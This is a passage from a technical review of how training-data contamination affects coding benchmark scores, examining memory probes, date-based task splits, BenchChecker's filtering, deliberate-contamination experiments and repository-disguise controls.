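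Many closed models return only text, so outsiders cannot use these methods on them. BenchChecker avoids the problem by testing whether a model can complete distinctive snippets from a repository.

### Hits, misses and use during a task

Even a word-for-word completion does not prove that the exact text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. After they removed those passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch, it still completed about 40 percent of them. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, it still completed about 1 percent. Near-copies in the training data explained many of the remaining completions, and others were predictable patterns such as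 counting.

A near-copy of the gold patch still counts as contamination, so the main worry with a match is that the model guessed it. A long, unusual match is convincing evidence that the solution, or something close to it, was in the training data, but a one-line match may not be. Neither shows whether the source was a repository snapshot, a pull request or the benchmark itself.

A model can fail to reproduce code for many reasons besides never having seen it. In a memory test for *BOBA*, Claude Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests to reproduce source code. In *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark on designing neutron instruments, results changed between runs even though the researchers had set the models to minimise randomness. A model may also remember the idea of a fix but write the code differently.

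The same caution applies when researchers compare finished solutions with gold patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026) made this comparison for successful solutions to refactoring and test-writing tasks, and did not find the cluster of near-copies that word-for-word recall would produce. It acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination.

Reciting code when asked is also different from using it in a task. GPT-5.2 recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter while solving a task, without being asked about it. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, wrote out one of *NeutronGym*'s reference designs from memory and then failed that task in both test conditions.

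*BOBA* reports the broadest comparison, using a benchmark that gives models series of 20 change requests in 140 Python repositories. In its memory test, models saw the first 40 percent of a changed block of code and had to write the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 19.2 percent of the blocks almost exactly, while the GPT models completed at most 1.7 percent. The median repository has only 46 stars, so models can memorise parts of projects that are not famous.

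Opus 5.5 also completed 13.8 percent of other old code from the same repositories. Matched by repository, its rate on the benchmark's changes was 4.0 points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 10.2, which does not clearly show that it remembered those changes better than the other code.

In the memory test, Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 blocks exactly. Its solutions to the corresponding requests contained on average only 20 percent of the lines in those blocks. Its completion rate for series was 4.6 points lower in the repositories it had memorised than in the rest, but the interval for this difference runs from −17.6 to +7.9, so an advantage of several points in the memorised repositories is still possible.

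## Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed tasks

A model that can recite a fix might have passed the task anyway, so memory probes do not show how much exposure adds to a score. To estimate that, researchers divide tasks into those a model could have seen in training and those it could not, then compare its success rates on the two groups. The gap between them is

gap = (c₁ − c₀) × d + b

Here d is again the average benefit of exposure, c₁ is the share of the supposedly exposed tasks that the model saw, and c₀ is the same share for the supposedly unexposed tasks. The last term, b, is the gap that would remain if the model had seen none of the tasks, for example because one group is easier. The gap equals d only if the split is perfect and the groups are equally hard.

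### Splitting tasks by date

Repository benchmarks took this design from LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues released in 2024. It collects programming contest problems and records their publication dates, so researchers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

The choice of tasks can also change conclusions about methods. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested ten techniques meant to improve the quality of generated code. On HumanEval+, an extended version of the HumanEval exercises that is probably in the training data, almost every technique made the two strongest models less accurate, by up to 9.94 points. On LiveCodeBench Pro contests held after every model's training cutoff, no technique changed accuracy by more than the margin of error. Exposure is one possible reason for the HumanEval+ losses. Another is that scores there were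 already near the maximum and had little room to rise.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of 1,319 tasks based on issues opened in 93 Python repositories between January 2024 and April 2025. The best system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet running in OpenHands, a program that lets a model open files, edit code and run commands. This system solved 19.25 percent of the SWE-bench-Live tasks and, with the same settings, 43.20 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

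Much of that difference could come from the size of the fixes. The median gold patch changes 24 lines in SWE-bench-Live and 7 in SWE-bench Verified. The system solved 48 percent of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose patch changed fewer than five lines in a single file, but less than 10 percent of those whose patch changed at least three files or more than 100 lines.

Zhang, He and colleagues also found that, within their benchmark, the system solved 22.96 percent of the 216 tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89 percent of the 1,103 tasks from other repositories. The gap could come from earlier exposure to the shared repositories or from developers tuning their systems on them. It cannot come from exposure to SWE-bench's tasks, because all the tasks compared here are newer than SWE-bench.

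The SWE-bench repositories are also larger, with an average of 744 files compared with 383, and success rates tend to be lower in large repositories. The gap might be wider than four points if the repositories were the same size. It might also be zero, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to +10 points even when every task is treated as independent. Tasks from the same project are not independent, so the true interval is probably wider.

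The 216 tasks are also a poor sample of SWE-bench. All but six come from Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray, and none comes from Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The other repositories in SWE-bench-Live are fairly well known too, since each needed more than 1,000 stars to qualify, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model would do on obscure or private code.

The system's success rate stayed roughly level from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, apart from a slight dip in late 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the model could have trained on fixes from early 2024 but not on those merged after its release. If exposure helped a lot, the rate should have fallen towards the end of the period. This result is weak evidence about older benchmarks, because fixes from 2024 had much less time to spread through forks,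 articles and training sets than the fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

### Fresh tasks and changing test conditions

SWE-rebench, the regularly updated benchmark from Nebius, marks a result as potentially contaminated if any task predates the model's release. The rule is cautious because training usually ends some time before release.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did better on SWE-bench Verified. The gap was largest for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3 percent on the new tasks. Qwen2.5-72B scored 11.3 and 9.3 percent.

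The new tasks may simply be less fair. People reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench uses a language model to rate how clear each issue is and how well the tests check the fix. The model's ratings of the tests matched those of human reviewers only 67 percent of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that vague or unsolvable tasks may lower their scores. Other replacements for SWE-bench Verified have the same problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

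Comparing two models on the same tasks removes much of this problem, because faulty tasks hurt both. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but scored 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. Greater exposure to SWE-bench Verified would produce this pattern. However, judging from the published percentages, there were only about 105 new tasks, which is too few to tell whether a five-point difference is real. The paper's standard errors, of roughly one point, understate the uncertainty in this comparison because they cover variation between five runs on the same tasks, but not variation from the choice of tasks.

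The February 2026 leaderboard has the same weakness. SWE-rebench (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 65.3 percent of 57 tasks, and GPT-5.2 second, with 64.4 percent. The top 16 entries are within seven points of each other, but the choice of tasks alone gives each score a margin of error of about 12 points. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports a later batch of 110 tasks from March to May 2026, which would reduce the margin to about 9 points.

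Changes in the test conditions can matter even more. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9 percent on the January 2026 tasks and 58.5 percent on the February tasks. Between the two, SWE-rebench removed worked examples from the prompt and dropped an 80-step limit. For some tasks, it also began to give models the names and parameters of the functions that the hidden tests call. The rise reflects both these changes and the new tasks. Anyone who compares an old score on SWE-bench Verified with a recent score on fresh tasks could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of exposure.

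### How BenchChecker sorts old tasks

BenchChecker, by Wu and colleagues, splits an existing benchmark instead of collecting new tasks. It labels a task as contaminated if the model's training data probably included the repository and the fix was still in the code at the model's training cutoff.

To test whether a model has seen a repository, BenchChecker looks for words that recur in it but are rare elsewhere. For example, a project may often use `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` together. BenchChecker gives the model a piece of code that stops just before the second word, collects many continuations and counts a hit if any supplies the missing word. It gives priority to words that a small language model cannot easily predict from the preceding code. When Wu and colleagues dropped the rarity requirement in a test on StarCoder, the share of unseen repositories that BenchChecker wrongly flagged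 rose from zero to 49 percent.

Some hits will be lucky guesses. If P₀ is the chance of a hit in a repository that the model has never seen, the probability of getting at least k hits in n attempts by luck is

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. Suppose a model gets 5 hits in 20 attempts. For Python, Wu and colleagues found that a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best, which gives p = 0.018, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Java code is more repetitive and the best value was about 0.2. The same five hits then give p = 0.37, which is no evidence at all.

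The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true because code within a project often follows the same patterns. BenchChecker removes near-duplicate queries to reduce this problem, and gives more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words.

BenchChecker searches for the fix without using the model being evaluated. It takes the repository as it stood at the training cutoff, strips out comments and formatting, and finds the function that the gold patch changed. It then compares the patch line by line with the code at the cutoff, using a separate model that measures similarity in meaning. If every part of the patch has a close match, BenchChecker counts the fix as present. If the result is unclear, it puts the cutoff code into the older, faulty version of the project and runs the benchmark's tests. If they pass, the cutoff code contains an equivalent fix.

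Wu and colleagues checked these labels on three models, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, treating The Stack v2 as the training data for all of them. The AUC was around 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5. But StarCoder and CodeGen2 came out in May 2023, and The Stack v2 was built from records of September 2023, so it cannot exactly match their training data. The check on StarCoder2 is sounder. For that model, the AUC was 0.945 on SWE-bench Verified, where BenchChecker flagged 98 percent of contaminated tasks and 9 percent of clean ones, and 0.838 on the Java benchmark GrowingBugs.

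### Scores after filtering

Wu and colleagues applied BenchChecker to results developers had submitted to two public leaderboards by October 2025. They compared each system's score on the full benchmark with its score on the tasks BenchChecker had not flagged. Among the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified, the score fell by up to 11.8 percent of its original value. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, it fell by up to 55.9 percent.

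The 55.9 percent is Llama 4's relative drop. It solved 20 of all 128 tasks (15.6 percent) and 4 of the 58 unflagged ones (6.9 percent), a difference of less than nine points. If five of its 20 solved tasks had been unflagged instead of four, the relative drop would have been 45 percent.

The table shows the best submission for each of six models on SWE-bench Verified. The last column adjusts for difficulty by giving each of the benchmark's four difficulty levels the same weight in the filtered score as in the full score.

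| Model | Release | Full score | Filtered score | Relative drop | Drop in points | Drop at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 17.6% | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 14.7% | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
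| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the relative drop in score fell from 42.5 percent in 2023 to 5.2 percent in 2025, and conclude that newer models generalise better. The trend is real but less steep than this comparison implies, because 5.2 percent is the smallest figure for any 2025 model, and the six models from that year average about 10 percent. The same loss in points is also a larger relative drop when the original score is low. In points, GPT-4o's drop was larger than GPT-4's, and GPT-5's was only about two points smaller than GPT-4's.

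The full score includes the unflagged tasks, so comparing flagged tasks directly with unflagged ones gives a wider gap. GPT-4 solved 25.8 percent of flagged tasks and 12.9 percent of unflagged ones, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 20 points. Doubao-Seed solved 81.0 and 74.7 percent, with an interval of −1 to +14 points, so its true gap could be zero or as large as GPT-4's.

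### One cell worked by hand

Wu and colleagues also report that contamination matters more on harder bugs. For tasks that reviewers expected to take a developer one to four hours, the scores of all ten top systems fell by more than 20 percent.

One of these systems, built by the company EPAM on Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 14 of the 42 tasks at this level, or 33.3 percent. BenchChecker left 25 of them unflagged, and the system solved 6 of those, or 24 percent. The relative drop is

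(33.3 − 24.0) / 33.3 = 28 percent

The 25 tasks are part of the 42, so the remaining 8 successes came from the other 17. The system solved 47.1 percent of the flagged tasks and 24 percent of the unflagged ones, a gap of 23 points with an approximate 95 percent interval from −6 to +52. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.18, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The ten systems' results are also not independent, because seven of the systems use models from the Claude 4 family and all ten attempted the same 42 tasks. If the unflagged tasks at this level happen to be unusually hard, every system will show a drop.

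### Fixes that lasted and fixes that did not

BenchChecker found strong evidence that every closed model had trained on all the repositories in both benchmarks. The repository test therefore excluded nothing, and the split depended only on whether the fix was still in the code at the cutoff. The comparison is mostly between fixes that lasted and fixes that maintainers later rewrote or removed.

The two kinds of fix may differ in ways unrelated to training data. Maintainers may rewrite a fix because it was incomplete, or because that part of the project is complicated and changes often. A long patch is also less likely to remain unchanged, and BenchChecker requires a match for every part of it. For Claude 4, 29 percent of the tasks expected to take under 15 minutes were unflagged, compared with 60 percent of those expected to take one to four hours.

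Filtering therefore leaves a harder set of tasks, which explains some of the drop in scores. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, the system with the 11.8 percent drop, went from 70.4 to 62.1 percent. With the original mix of difficulty levels, its filtered score would be 65.1 percent, so the change in difficulty accounts for more than a third of the drop. This adjustment is rough because tasks within a difficulty level still vary a great deal.

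Scores also depend on how the issue is written. Wu and colleagues looked at the unflagged tasks on which the top ten systems all had the same result. Of the 61 tasks that every system solved, 21 had issues that suggested the solution. In one, a user of the web framework Flask asked for a `ValueError` when a name is empty, which is what the gold patch adds. Of the 25 tasks that every system failed, none had such a hint, and 15 required changes to more than one file. If flagged and unflagged tasks differ in how often they contain hints, the resulting difference in scores will look like an effect of exposure.

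There were also 30 flagged tasks that all ten systems failed. In 16 of them, the systems looked for the bug in the wrong place, and having trained on a fix doesn't help a model that never finds the code to change. One of the 16 was a Django task that needed a one-line fix in the function `_get_timezone_name`, but a model rewrote a function in another file.

BenchChecker's split avoids one weakness of splitting by date. Tasks from after the cutoff use code that has changed since the model was trained, so a lower score on them can reflect less familiarity with the project as well as less exposure to the tasks. BenchChecker compares old tasks from the same well-known projects, so the two groups are more similar in code age and project fame.

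### New repositories with old code

Wu and colleagues used RepoBench, a benchmark in which models predict the next line of code in a repository, to find out how often models have already learned code from newly created repositories. They tested three models on 580 repositories created between October and December 2023, a period that overlaps little with the models' training data.

BenchChecker flagged 78 of the 580 repositories for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o. These counts are 12 to 14 percent of the total, although Wu and colleagues put the share at about 15 percent. Some of the flags are probably false alarms, because they used a threshold of p < 0.05, which could flag up to 29 repositories by chance.

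One repository flagged for all three models combines several Java teaching projects. A project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Because of such copying, c₀ in the formula may be well above zero even when every task appears to postdate the cutoff.

The models also predicted the exact line up to 60 percent more often in flagged repositories than in the others. Part of that advantage may come from the kind of code involved, since copied teaching projects and templates are probably easier to predict than original work.

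### Why the gap can shrink while exposure grows

The shrinking gap seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified is "increasingly contaminated" and mismeasures progress at the frontier. But contamination could be growing even as the gap shrinks, because the gap reflects only the difference in exposure between the two groups of tasks. If a model has seen nearly all the tasks in both groups, its scores on both can be inflated without any gap between them.

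Suppose exposure adds 15 points, the model has seen every flagged task, and the flagged and unflagged tasks are equally hard. If the model has also seen 10 percent of the unflagged tasks, the gap is 13.5 points. If it has seen 80 percent of them, the gap is 3 points, even though the overall score is more inflated.

Newer models have probably seen more of the unflagged tasks. BenchChecker does not look for fixes in issue discussions, pull requests or copies of the benchmark, and SWE-bench has been public since late 2023. It can also miss fixes that survive only in older copies of the code. In the tests on The Stack v2, such fixes made up 87 percent of the ones its patch search missed. A later cutoff gives maintainers more time to rewrite fixes, so the unflagged group grew from 132 tasks for GPT-4 to 174 for Claude 4. The newer model may have seen the fixes for many of the added tasks in an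 older crawl or a fork.

High scores also leave less room for a gap. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97 percent by 1 September 2026, so it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 174 tasks that BenchChecker left unflagged for Claude 4, filtering would lower the score by 5.8 percent in relative terms. A drop that small could come from a model that remembers most of the fixes or from one that can solve nearly all the tasks unaided.

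Wu and colleagues studied average scores on submissions up to October 2025, while OpenAI was concerned with small improvements among the newest models. A modest average effect can still distort these small improvements. Doubao-Seed's drop of 4.1 points is about two-thirds as large as the rise in the best score over the six months before OpenAI's announcement.

Two further measurements would help distinguish better generalisation from wider exposure. Researchers could run memory probes separately on flagged and unflagged tasks. If recent models recall the unflagged fixes almost as often, the small gap does not show that exposure has stopped mattering. Researchers could also test the same models on new tasks from the same 12 repositories, with fixes of similar size and the same human review. If scores on those tasks have risen as fast as scores on SWE-bench Verified, most of the progress is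 real.

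## Experiments that add or remove the model's prior knowledge

Researchers who compare old tasks with new ones cannot be sure that the two groups would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither. They can avoid this problem by training a model themselves on data that includes a random selection of the test questions and leaves out the rest. In the formula gap = (c₁ − c₀) × d + b, c₁ is then 1 and c₀ is 0, and the random selection makes b zero on average. The gap in scores therefore directly estimates d, the benefit of exposure.

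Training the largest models for these experiments is too expensive, so researchers leave them unchanged and withhold something during the test, such as the repository or names the models might recognise.

### How many copies a model needs

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held out 10,000, and inserted others at random points in the training data, up to 144 times each. They first removed near-duplicates, which would have exposed the models to some of the held-out questions.

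The table shows the accuracy of models that received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest model's. More training text weakened the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but made no measurable difference at 300.

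In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained each size on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted text, and used up to 256 copies of each test item. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies usually had less effect.

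A multiple-choice test only requires the model to choose the right option, whereas a coding model has to write a whole solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied written solutions to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. At about 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

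Long solutions are harder to recite because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorized text. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 and samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution 2 percent of the time. If it always picks the most probable token, it can reproduce both. In the largest model, with 316 copies, switching from the most probable token to sampling cut accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100 percent on solutions of 400 tokens. Gold patches in SWE-bench Verified are usually only a few lines long, so their length does little to prevent recitation.

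### Forgetting and later training

Models can forget test questions if they continue training on new text. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of each of four benchmarks. Its accuracy on them rose by 17 percentage points on average. They then resumed normal training for 13 percent of the time that remained, and 87 percent of the gain disappeared.

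Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The share of an early update that directly remains after later steps is

w = Π (1 − γᵢ × λ)

where γᵢ is the learning rate at step i, λ is the weight decay, and Π means that the terms for all the later steps are multiplied together. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997 percent, so 5 percent remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent.

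The timing of exposure matters. Wei and colleagues found that a model did not retain test items inserted only in the first quarter of training and remembered items from the last quarter better than items spread across the whole run. Bordt and colleagues instead found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training.

A fix in a popular repository is unlikely to appear only once, early in training, because many copies exist. Bordt and colleagues also found that forgetting depended on new text. When they kept training a model on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.

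Later training can restore the advantage a model gains from seeing test questions, even after that advantage seems to have gone. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained four models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. They added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises) to the first 2 billion tokens. Scores jumped, then fell almost to those of models that had not seen the questions.

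They then trained both groups on separate, uncontaminated exercises, using either worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reinforcement learning. In most cases, the contaminated models scored 2 to 4 points higher. After fine-tuning, this lead appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks, but after reinforcement learning, a smaller lead also appeared on related tests that the researchers had not inserted. The published error bars do not cover variation between training runs, which could account for part of such small differences. Still, a developer who checks for contamination only before these final stages could miss it.

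Contamination during fine-tuning may have a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it raised scores by an average of 8.82 points across six reasoning benchmarks. Subsequent reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect but did not make the models forget the questions.

### Gains on tasks the model has not seen

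Exposure to some tasks in a benchmark can also raise scores on the others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on half of the MBPP test problems. The training data contained either exact copies or reworded versions of these problems, with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5.

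| Training | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

After training on reworded versions of half the problems, the model's scores on the two halves differ by only 1.5 points, but both are 7 to 9 points above the original model's. Comparing only the two halves would suggest that the training had almost no effect. The rise on the half left out of training could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The evidence is clearer on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, where training on either exact or reworded copies of half the problems raised accuracy on both halves by about 20 points.

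The experiments with contamination during initial training mostly found no such transfer. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of exam questions into the training data, and the models still could not answer the originals. The difference may come from the training method, because fine-tuning on worked solutions shows a model how to approach a type of problem. Developers who fine-tune on thousands of SWE-bench-style tasks could therefore raise their SWE-bench scores without training on any of the benchmark's own tasks.

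How a solution appears in the training data also matters. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA and StarCoder on code samples from the models' training data and on altered versions the models had not seen. Scores were higher on the training samples only when the question and answer had appeared together. Seeing the question alone, the answer alone, or both in separate places made no significant difference.

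This suggests that a pull request, which pairs a problem with its fix, is a more harmful source of contamination than a repository snapshot. But the study used short, separate pieces of code. In a repository task, the prompt also includes the code around the bug, and a snapshot contains that code together with the fix.

*SWE-smith* (2025) comes closest to adding repository familiarity on purpose. It trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 700 trajectories each, one using only artificial bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, and the other using tasks from 100 repositories. The SymPy specialist solved 21.2 percent of 22 later SymPy issues, compared with 13.6 percent for the other copy. This suggests that familiarity helps, but the difference is less than two tasks.

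### From small models to large ones

Across the experiments, d grows with the number of copies and the size of the model, and shrinks as the model trains on more new text. Some evidence suggests that these trends continue as models grow. In the OLMo experiments, a model with 5.9 times as many parameters needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to lose the same share of its gain, but that comparison covers only two model sizes, about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

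The exact numbers do not apply to Llama 3 70B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller Hubble runs. Four copies in 100 billion tokens are as dense as 600 copies in 15 trillion, but a larger model may be able to memorize them at a lower density. Llama 3 70B also trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the ratio in the first table. A few stray copies would probably help it less than that table suggests, but a fix that appears in hundreds of forks could help it a great deal.

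None of the deliberate-contamination experiments used repository tasks either. A coding agent can run tests, so a vague memory of a fix might be enough for it to reach a working patch, but it might also find the same patch without that memory. Researchers would have to insert repository tasks into training data and retrain a capable model to find out which happens more often.

### Hiding the names in a repository

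Disguising a repository reduces the use of prior knowledge without retraining the model. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their disguise separately on three models. Rewording the issue lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by at most 2 points. Changing the repository's file, class and function names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than reordering or rewriting the code near the fix did.

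With the full disguise, the three models lost 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 points. A fourth model had the largest reported drop, 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so that figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

Most of the extra work went into finding the relevant code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and produced the same patch both times. But the new names may also be less helpful. For example, renaming can turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, from which even a newcomer would learn less about what the class does.

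Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model had solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance variation could hide.

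### Code-QA-Bench and the closed-book control

For Code-QA-Bench, Zhang and colleagues used ten of SWE-bench's 12 repositories, leaving out Flask and Requests because they had too little documentation. They wrote 528 questions answerable from code, split equally among what, why, where and how. A language model removed claims that could not be checked in the code from the gold answers to these questions. The gold answers to another 100 questions came from the documentation alone.

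Each model answered every question closed-book, with code only, and with the full repository, including its documentation. In the code-only condition, the model could search and read a copy of the repository that kept the original names but had no manuals, comments or built-in descriptions of functions.

| Model | 528: closed-book | 528: code only | 528: with documentation | 100: closed-book | 100: code only | 100: with documentation |
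|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.682 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.928 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.639 | 0.859 | 0.950 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 | 0.636 | 0.840 | 0.893 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Access to the code raised the average by 0.357 on the 528 questions. The 0.23 gain in the paper's abstract comes from the 100 documentation questions. Documentation added only 0.007 on the 528 questions and 0.071 on the 100 documentation questions, as intended.

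Leaked questions probably do not explain the closed-book scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, so they did not exist when it was trained, and Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark only in May 2026. The repositories and their manuals, however, had been public for years. If a model answers a new question with a detail of a project's code that it could not have guessed, it probably has repository familiarity, meaning it learned the detail from the project or from something written about it.

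To separate familiarity from general knowledge and guesswork, researchers would need a baseline from code outside the models' training data. If similar questions about a private repository produced a closed-book score of 0.30, familiarity would account for about 0.20 of the 0.50 average. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) uses less-studied repositories, which should reduce familiarity, but it does not provide this baseline for the same questions.

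### How far the scores can be trusted

One third of each Code-QA-Bench score is for specificity, which measures whether the answer names particular files, functions or code patterns. An answer with invented file names could get 0 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness but 5 for specificity, and so score 0.33 overall. On the 100 documentation questions, closed-book answers averaged 2.9 for accuracy, 2.7 for completeness and 3.7 for specificity.

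Without the specificity points, the closed-book average on these questions falls from 0.629 to 0.569, and the code-only average falls from 0.860 to 0.803. The specificity points therefore make the models' prior knowledge look greater than it is, but they have little effect on the measured gain from reading the code, which is 0.231 with them and 0.234 without them.

All the scores come from one judge, GPT-5.4, which saw the gold answer but not the repository. Zhang and colleagues did not compare its scores with those of people or another model, and people did not check the questions and gold answers. An automated check fully passed 38.4 percent of the answers and raised minor warnings about the other 61.6 percent, which stayed in the benchmark. If a gold answer is wrong, the judge may penalise a model for correctly describing the code.

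Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the questions and gold answers, was also tested on them and had the highest closed-book score on both sets. Zhang and colleagues consider the author bias negligible in the code-only condition because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.892 on the 528 questions and Claude 0.891. These nearly equal scores do not rule out an advantage for Claude, since DeepSeek might have had a larger lead on questions from another author. The bias could matter more in the closed-book condition, where a model gains if its own idea of the important points matches the gold answer.

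These problems affect comparisons between models more than the estimate of how much code access helps overall. Each model answered the same questions with and without the repository, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain its gain from access. Searching training data or comparing old and new tasks cannot isolate the effect of access in this way.

The closed-book test does not measure how much familiarity helps once a model can read the code. DeepSeek had the lowest closed-book score but matched Claude in the code-only condition, so the two scores need not rise together. A model that already knows an answer may gain nothing from that knowledge if it can easily look the answer up.

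Chen and colleagues' disguise gives a rough estimate of that remaining benefit. On 144 questions about three other repositories, it lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 73.0 to 72.4. With the disguise, DeepSeek took about 35 steps per question, up from 24. For a model that can search thoroughly, familiarity with a repository may shorten the search more than it improves the score.

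## Questions that repeat the author's own schema

A model that is familiar with a repository can find an answer with less searching. A question that names the code containing the answer can also shorten the search, even if the model has never seen the repository.

People who know a project well tend to write questions in the terms of its schema, so they name items that a stranger would have to find. A schema is the set of names, categories and relations by which people organise a database, a code index or a project. A database schema lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. In a software project, the schema includes the names of files, classes, functions and settings, and how they depend on one another.

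### The schema mention rate

The schema mention rate is the share of the schema elements needed for an answer that the question names outright. If N is the set of elements needed and M is the set of those that the question names, then

schema mention rate = |M| / |N|

In a hypothetical booking program for a sports centre, the function `cancel_booking` uses the class `RefundPolicy` to decide whether to refund a customer who cancels. `RefundPolicy` compares the time left before the booking with the setting `notice_hours`, which is 24. If the customer gave enough notice, the program records a refund in the table `ledger`.

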